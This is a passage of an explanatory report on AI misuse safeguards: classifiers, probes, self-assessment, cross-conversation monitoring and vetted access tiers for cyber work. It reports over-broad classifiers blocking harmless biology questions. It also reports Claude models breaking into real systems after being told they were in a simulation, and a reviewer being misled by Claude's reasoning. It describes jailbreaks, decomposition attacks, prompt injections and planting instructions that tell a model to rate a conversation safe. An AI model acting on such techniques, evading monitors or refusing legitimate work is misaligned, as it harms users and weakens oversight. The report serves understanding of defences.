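The improvement in refusals is less certain. The 0.05% figure comes from a "shadow" deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the result. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even less.

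To test resistance to jailbreaks, Anthropic again asked people to find one method that would get the protected model to answer a set of forbidden questions, this time eight. Language models wrote a checklist for each question from an unprotected model's answers. A reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items as the unprotected model's reply did. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no method that got the model to answer all eight questions.

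One vulnerability is too few to establish a precise rate. If the final system had been no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one in nine chance of producing one or none. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments to testers.

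According to a footnote in the paper, testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme found at least one, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The final system may have similar weaknesses that 1,736 hours of testing didn't reveal.

### Google's probes and off-the-shelf guards

Google has also put probes into its products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because they closely resemble defensive security work and, to some extent, ordinary programming. The probes in the study monitor only the request, whereas Anthropic's system also monitors the reply.

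The researchers' main problem was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. The probes did badly partly because they averaged scores across the whole prompt, so 20 suspicious tokens in a prompt of 20,000 would count for only 0.1% of the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that use the highest score in the prompt, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

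Google's cascade accepts the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a general Gemini model. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe cannot block anything until the larger classifier has scored it too. The Google team's best combination used Gemini in about 8% of cases and made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. In another comparison, a cascade did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Neither the probes nor the cascade did much to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts to the defence.

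Companies without their own classifiers can buy or download one. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five such products with general models asked only whether a prompt was harmful. The general models did better overall. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Nvidia's NeMo, the best specialised product, wrongly flagged about 19% of harmless prompts and itself relied on a general model, the older GPT-3.5. LLM Guard, another of the products, recognised some known jailbreaks but missed nearly every harmful question asked directly.

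The study covered only single prompts and outdated models, and the researchers had no access to the classifiers that large labs use internally. It therefore doesn't show that specialised training is useless. Constitutional Classifiers are general models with specialised training, and in Anthropic's 2025 tests they outperformed a larger Claude model that had only received instructions to classify. Google's best probes performed about as well as Gemini models asked to judge the same prompts. A probe can be tiny and still work well because it uses a large model's activations. Together, the studies suggest that good detection depends on a capable general model somewhere in the system, but that the part doing the checking can be small.

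Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests they can recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it classified as harmful in a separate query, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate check can therefore help even if the same model performs it.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

If harmful exchanges are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. Only 95 of its roughly 5,095 flags are then correct, which is less than 2%.

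The result depends on the assumed number of harmful exchanges. If there were 10,000 instead of 100, the same classifier would catch 9,500 and still raise about 5,000 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A lab doesn't know the number, because it can't count the harmful exchanges that its safeguards missed. As with bans, though, reviewers can check a random sample of flags to estimate what share are correct.

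Closing an account over a single flag would be unfair, because the flag may be wrong. Blocking one answer does less damage in that case, and labs can review the account afterwards for further evidence.

Some users can also face a high rate of false alarms even when the average is low. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million exchanges are about biology and that all 5,000 false alarms fall among them. The classifier then wrongly blocks 5% of biology exchanges and no others. A biologist who sends 20 messages a day about their work would be wrongly blocked about once a day.

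### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse the request. If the classifier flags the exchange only after the model has begun to answer, the user gets only part of a reply. Anthropic now often passes the request to a less capable model instead.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successors 5.1 and 5.2 pass some requests to other Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8, while requests about sensitive biology or chemistry and a few kinds of work on building advanced AI models go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. If a user tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning, neither Fable nor another model answers.

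Users can turn off the automatic switch, and the conversation then pauses so that they can edit the message or choose another model. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the switch themselves. Otherwise, their software only receives a notice that the model has stopped. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else that Fable reads, so a user can be blocked because of text that somebody else wrote.

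Sending a flagged request to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. This is safe only if the weaker model can't give an attacker the same dangerous help, which Anthropic judges subject by subject. It switches some hacking requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, but leaves biology questions with Opus 5 because it considers that model less capable than Fable 5 of long, original research.

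Anthropic charges for some requests even when its classifiers block them before any answer appears. The charge applies to requests about biology, work on advanced AI models, and distillation, and Anthropic says it is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The company says these subjects have the fewest false positives, but a legitimate user who is wrongly blocked still has to pay.

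Anthropic initially hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Within days of the launch, the company called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made it visible.

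### How much legitimate work do classifiers block?

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a classifier aimed at weapons of mass destruction, so it doesn't apply to Fable 5, whose classifiers also cover hacking and much of ordinary biology. Fable 5's classifiers are also deliberately broad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to reduce the chance of letting a harmful one through. This margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

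At the launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reported that outside testers who concentrated on technical work found much higher rates. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Fable redirected about 8% of tasks to Opus. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

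The effect on test scores depends on how the tester treats refusals. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. The higher score is closer to what a subscriber gets in Anthropic's apps, and the lower one is closer to what a developer gets without setting up the switch to Opus.

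*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test on a personal website, used 120 plainly harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. The classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
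| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to estimate block rates precisely, but the classifier was clearly reacting to biology in general. The computer security result seems to contradict Vals AI's, possibly because the security classifier targets practical tasks and lets textbook questions through.

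These measurements describe Fable 5 as it was in June. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now get through much more often.

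Professional biologists gained less because the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecule design when it flags the work as dual-use. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. Harmful work is hard to distinguish from legitimate medicine, which can require dangerous steps. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't say how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction weakened safety.

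In computer security, by contrast, Anthropic first made its safeguards stricter. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine programming and debugging more often. Anthropic had found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the new classifier may have added little protection.

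Classifiers block some legitimate security work by design. Anthropic has published a specification that sorts security tasks into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Debugging is benign, so blocking it is an error. Penetration testing is "high-risk dual use", and the classifier is supposed to block it even though the usage policy allows it with the client's consent. Blocking it would therefore count as a false positive under the usage policy but not under the specification.

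In September 2026, Anthropic relaxed one of these restrictions with Fable 5.1, letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Even so, improved classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at its launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

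## How do labs find misuse that no single request reveals?

Some misuse becomes visible only when a reviewer looks at several requests together, such as two questions whose answers combine to explain how to steal an older car. Researchers call splitting a harmful task in this way a decomposition attack. A user could assemble a kit for stealing passwords from three requests that office workers also make: a polite email from a company's IT department, a web page that stores whatever people type into it, and a script that sends one email to a long list of addresses.

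A reviewer who sees the whole conversation can notice when requests that look harmless separately add up to misuse. The account's history also shows repetition and scale. One flirtatious message to a stranger means little, but 400 in a week under 30 different names suggest a romance scam. The history also shows what the model refused before the user found a wording that worked. By comparing accounts, a reviewer may find a group whose members each do a small part of the same scheme, or a banned user who has come back with the same prompts.

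Each wider view means examining more text from more people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Labs therefore use software to scan most of the text and show their staff only a small selection.

### Grouping and summarising conversations

Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, sorts conversations by theme. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse*, it extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as the topic and the number of exchanges, under instructions to remove personal details. It then groups similar conversations, gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A group called "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" would attract the analysts' attention. Anthropic used Clio to monitor questions about elections around the world in 2024.

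Most detection tools require staff to decide in advance which keywords or kinds of abuse to look for. Clio instead groups conversations by what people are doing, and Anthropic used it to find malicious uses that its other tools had missed. The method suits large-scale misuse, because thousands of similar prompts from a spam network will form their own group, but prompts from one person planning a poisoning probably won't. Clio removes personal details to protect users, so analysts need another way to find out who is behind a suspicious group.

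Anthropic needed a different method after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Such an agent can produce more clicks and screenshots than anyone has time to read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes having a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries. Suppose a customer has Claude open a web page, click an advertisement and close the page. One such session could be a test of the page, but a summary of 10,000 such sessions would point to advertising fraud.

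Anything the first summary leaves out is also missing from the second. If the model describes a scammer's message as "customer outreach", the second summary will make the account look like it belongs to a sales team. An analyst who doubts the summary has to read the original conversation, if the company still has it. Sumers and colleagues presented the method as early research with room to improve.

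### Self-assessment

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with one sentence explaining its judgement. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment.

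The assessment takes little extra computing because Claude doesn't have to process the conversation again. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for every new word. When Claude finishes a reply, the whole conversation is still in the cache, so Claude only has to process the added instruction and write a few more tokens. The extra computing comes to less than 2%, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

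According to the same account, Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude learned only from the assessments, so the harmful conversations didn't teach it to behave badly. In the second, Anthropic rewarded Claude for assessments that had the right format, correctly identified the harm and its category, noted any refusal, and gave a priority close to the stronger model's.

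At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, instructed to act as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, not the share of all misuse that Anthropic catches. For example, a new kind of fraud that both models overlook wouldn't count as a miss.

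Larger models do much better. 凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. The largest model's score is higher than Fable 5's, presumably because the tests used different conversations. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of those cases. This suggests that Claude applies a general understanding of harm rather than just a memorised list, so it may also catch misuse that nobody has anticipated.

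### From flags to suspicious accounts

A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking replies. It is about 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final weapons classifier refused, and because harmful conversations are rare, most flags could be false alarms. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment for offline monitoring. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's software groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

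Repeated flags are much better evidence of misuse than single ones. Suppose an innocent user has 20 conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of three or more flags is then about 0.1%. A second user also has 20 conversations, five of them harmful, and the software has a 78% chance of flagging each harmful one. That user will get at least three flags more than 90% of the time.

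But a rule of three flags would still refer about 1,000 innocent people a day to reviewers on a service with a million such users. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they won't be for a toxicologist whose ordinary work looks dangerous and who might collect three false flags in one morning. The priority scores and one-sentence explanations should help reviewers dismiss such cases quickly.

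Anthropic reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods missed and has helped improve its other classifiers. In one case described by 凤凰网, it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer of Anthropic's API, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment exposed a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that the method finds real offenders, but its main limitation is that it can find them late. A customer who has committed 100,000 violations has had plenty of time to do harm, even if Claude refused some of the requests.

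### Could a deceived model judge itself?

A prompt that misleads Claude into helping could also mislead its self-assessment. A small moderation model may understand less of the conversation, but it is isolated from that prompt. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls self-assessment a circular dependency. He expects companies to combine it with separate controls that the model cannot override.

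How serious the problem is depends on how the user got Claude to help. A model can help with something even when it can recognise the harm. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models answered prompts that they classified as harmful in a separate query. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) describes a similar gap in AI agents that operate phones. The agents were aware of the harm, but this awareness was suppressed while they carried out the task. Three defences that revived the awareness all reduced misuse, and asking Claude about the conversation after it has replied may work in the same way. But of the three, a detector outside the agent offered the best balance of cost, applicability and performance, which supports keeping a separate check as well.

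A model that believes a false story is harder to correct. If a thief has persuaded Claude that a company agreed to a security test, Claude will probably keep believing it. Some evidence comes from the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems after testers had told it that it was in a simulation. Claude's explanations also convinced an automated reviewer. Klain (2026), in *Confidently Incorrect*, a commentary on Anthropic's investigation, reports that the reviewer flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the commands and their results.

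The reviewer in that investigation was separate from the model that had acted, so separation alone isn't enough. The reviewer also has to judge the actions without seeing the story that justified them. A model that assesses itself from the cached conversation can't do that, because the conversation includes the story. The 78% figure doesn't settle the question, because the stronger classifier used for comparison may have been misled by some of the same stories, and then neither model would have raised a flag.

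Anthropic's test of self-assessment as a live block gives a rough idea of how well it works against determined attackers, whose success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. About two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded still did. Unlike a block, offline monitoring doesn't alert attackers, but now that Anthropic has described the method, they could try to plant instructions in a conversation that tell Claude to rate it as safe.

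Self-assessment also inherits any blind spots of the model used to teach it. It offers little protection against a model that deliberately deceives people, since such a model could also lie in its assessment.

### What should a monitor look at?

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how much a monitor should see and what it should judge. The three Oxford researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user had split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests, sometimes with harmless requests mixed in. In others, the danger came from a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. The agent then obeys the instruction as though its user had written it.

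The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations. Most were general language models that gave each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Some received only the agent's latest message, while others received the whole conversation so far. Some assessed whether the requests, taken together, were harmful, and others assessed what the agent was doing.

The study also measured when each monitor raised its first flag. In one transcript, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and at message 25 commits to sending it. It then collects the stolen passwords, logs in and, at message 68, mails the victim's data to the attacker. The researchers counted a flag as well timed if it came between messages 25 and 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

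The table shows results for four monitors, all run on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor sees and judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks flagged at the right time | Injections caught | Injections flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; judges the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
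| Whole conversation; judges the requests together | 96% | 17% | Too many false alarms | Too many false alarms |
| Whole conversation; judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out by a first model; a second model scores them | 93% | 50% | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Monitors catch more tasks split across messages when given the whole conversation. The monitor given only the latest message missed more than a fifth of these tasks, while those given more context missed between 4% and 7%.

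Judging the agent's actions makes the biggest difference for injections. A monitor that judged the requests couldn't get its false alarm rate below 63%, partly because of how the researchers defined a false alarm. Their harmless transcripts contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent had ignored them. A monitor that reacted to the instructions therefore flagged both, though a security team might want to know about a failed attack.

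The last two monitors in the table did best overall. The one that works from quotations uses an idea from earlier research, which found that monitors often do better with less information. Similarly, Anthropic's reviewer did much better without Claude's reasoning.

The monitors' timing was poor mostly because they flagged split tasks too early, often at a preparatory step. Early flags would be a serious fault in a system that interrupts agents automatically, but they matter less in offline monitoring, where the conversation is already over and a reviewer can read all of it.

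Many monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent had refused. Even monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of refusals with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as errors because no harm followed. A refused request can still be useful evidence to someone reviewing an account, particularly if the user then tries ten other wordings. Anthropic's self-assessment records refusals separately, which lets reviewers treat them differently.

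The main monitors in the study reread the conversation at each step but kept no running record of how suspicious it seemed. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues that suggests such a record can be important. An agent spread a hidden task over a series of changes to a computer program. Monitors that were just given more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it. Anthropic's nightly count of flags is a simple record of this kind, and it also covers separate conversations, which a monitor that reads one transcript at a time cannot connect.

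The results probably overstate how well these monitors would work in practice. They were measured at a false positive rate of 10%, ten times the rate Anthropic used for its self-assessment figures. One model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools, and language models also labeled the message where the harm began in each split task. When a second model labeled 40 of those transcripts, its label matched the original exactly in only about two-thirds of cases. The benchmark also doesn't test the monitors against attackers who know about them and try to evade them.

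### Why monitoring conflicts with privacy

A classifier can check a single exchange without storing it, but labs need records to compare requests over time. Records also let labs find incidents that an earlier search missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken out of its security tests, but the search missed a set of transcripts of runs in which Claude had internet access. Staff came across the set in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. That incident would probably have remained unknown if Anthropic had deleted the transcripts.

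Many companies insist on zero data retention. A bank doesn't want its customers' details on a supplier's servers, where a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them. A law firm has a duty to keep its clients' affairs confidential.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives misuse by outsiders as one reason. Criminals sometimes steal a company's login details and use its access to Claude, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because the data storage conflicted with privacy rules, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

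On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic accepted that, for several weeks or months, it could check these customers' individual requests but couldn't look for patterns across them.

### Keeping the records with the customer

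Enterprise Frontier Safeguards uses automatic monitors to read stored conversations and look for harmful patterns across requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The system puts the conversations in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic and the cloud companies keep no copy once the data has moved there. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, and the company doesn't use them to train its models or classifiers. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could start keeping prompts and replies on their own servers when the public beta opened in November 2026.

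When the monitors find something suspicious, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team can retrieve the report from storage or send it to the software the team already uses for security alerts. Nobody at Anthropic reads the alert, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so the customer must provide staff to investigate. The customer also pays for the storage.

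This division of work makes sense when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if its login details have been stolen, and its staff can tell better than Anthropic whether an employee really was working at three in the morning. The bank also wants to know about a dishonest employee, or an AI agent that has broken into an internal database without anyone asking it to. Anthropic monitors for such agents as well as for deliberate misuse.

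Sending warnings to the customer works badly when the customer is the offender. A company that sells illegal spyware would receive a warning about its own activity and could ignore it, or use it to learn what the monitors detect. Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible, so it can try to keep such customers out, but a careful check at the start won't catch an honest-looking company that turns to crime later. Anthropic's live safeguards still apply to each request.

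Anthropic also gives up much of what makes offline monitoring useful. Its investigators can't read a suspicious conversation to judge whether the flag was right, so they can't measure the false positive rate on this traffic themselves. They can't use a new kind of attack to improve the classifiers, or compare prompts across customers to find a group attacking through several companies. Anthropic found the operations in its threat reports through this kind of work. If large businesses move to the new system, what Anthropic knows about misuse of its strongest models will come increasingly from its remaining customers' traffic.

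Customers also set their own retention periods, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. If a customer deletes everything after two days, the monitors can't connect requests that an attacker has spread over a month. The arrangement also isn't quite as private as ordinary zero data retention, because the conversations still exist and software still reads them. A hacker who breaks into the customer's cloud may find them.

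### Comparable systems at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached a similar compromise shortly before Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing "Private Safety Processing" with its first customers. Like Anthropic's system, it looks for patterns across related interactions. Customers can keep the data on infrastructure they control, or let OpenAI store it encrypted with keys that the customers hold.

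The two approaches differ mainly in who learns about a problem. OpenAI's software sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or replies. OpenAI can therefore respond even if the customer does nothing, for example by restricting the account or asking for an explanation. But it would have to act on limited evidence, and a customer that did nothing wrong might have to disclose confidential conversations to prove it. How much privacy this preserves depends on the signal. A label such as "possible credential theft" reveals little, but a detailed category attached to a named employee could reveal a lot.

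When a customer uses Claude through a service that Google manages, Google runs the safeguards, including some of this monitoring, and the data stays within Google's environment, as Pogorelec explains. Amazon does the same for Bedrock. Google says it monitors its own AI products with automatic detection and human review, but its public account is much more general than what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about their new systems.

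## Who gets access to the most capable and least restricted models?

A classifier that can't distinguish a security consultant from a thief has to allow both or block both. Providers therefore increasingly consider who is making the request. They use access tiers, which are levels of capability or permissiveness open only to users who meet set conditions, and reserve the least restricted models for people who have proved their identity and described their work.

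OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reasoning with the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may want to either repair the flaws or exploit them. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier restrictions had obstructed people acting in good faith, and it decided to relax them for users it had reason to trust. An identity check doesn't prove good intentions, but it deters people who won't give their names and gives the provider someone to hold responsible if monitoring later finds abuse.

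### What the providers are holding back

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show what the strongest models can do without their safeguards. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

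The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

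The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so these results don't show what a subscriber can do. Thesis9 also points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-staffed company would be a harder target. But each run cost only $50, so an attacker with the same access could afford many failed attempts.

OpenAI calls its own threshold for this level of ability "Critical". A model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached this level.

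### OpenAI's three levels in May 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April it began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as TestingCatalog reported, and added higher levels of access for users who went through stricter checks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels that existed in May.

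| Level | Who could use it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Anyone | General work, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, assessing vulnerabilities, analysing malware, checking that a repair works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks, and confirming in a controlled setting that a flaw is exploitable |

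Users at the middle level got the same model with classifiers that blocked less, though OpenAI still blocked credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems. Users at the top level got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version that OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much better at hacking.

OpenAI also had to protect the approved accounts, since a criminal who steals one gets its permissions without any vetting. It required logins that resist phishing, such as hardware security keys, which respond only to the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing useful. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system met this requirement.

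OpenAI published an example of how the access levels differ. To check that a repair has worked, a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. With standard safeguards, either a classifier flags the chat and directs the user to the access programme, or the model declines and offers a scanner that looks for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

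The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers a way to check for the flaw without exploiting it. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for the attack and tries it on the practice server.

Neither request contains evidence that the user owns the website. At the top level, OpenAI has largely replaced judging each request with vetting the user weeks or months earlier. If the vetting was wrong, little will correct it when the request arrives, so OpenAI has to rely on monitoring.

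### How access changed with newer models

In August, OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, such as the software that screens requests, but left the model's trained refusals in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better at some specialised hacking tasks.

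OpenAI tested how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards barely changed the responses to these requests, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. A provider that wants to help penetration testers must therefore train a different version of the model as well as relax its classifiers. Blue probably helps more with ordinary defensive work, which this test didn't cover.

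The numbers also show how much protection depends on the vetting for Red, since an impostor who got through would face very few refusals.

OpenAI has kept the two tiers for the GPT-6 models but made it harder to get access to the strongest models. The table shows access as of the end of November 2026.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
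| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

This is a step back for independent researchers. In May, a verified individual could use OpenAI's best general model with fewer refusals. Now the same person gets standard safeguards on Astra and every later model. They also can't apply for Red, which OpenAI offers only to businesses and other organisations, though it says a few individuals have access as an exception.

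OpenAI was also cautious with Astra's initial release. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra to defensive tasks such as code review and blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Approval takes effect only once an organisation's administrator turns Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Customers may use it only for internal security work and may not resell it or build it into a product. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. A customer with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing.

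### From Project Glasswing to open applications

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It initially offered the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported about 40 such organisations and contrasted this with OpenAI's attempt to reach defenders more widely.

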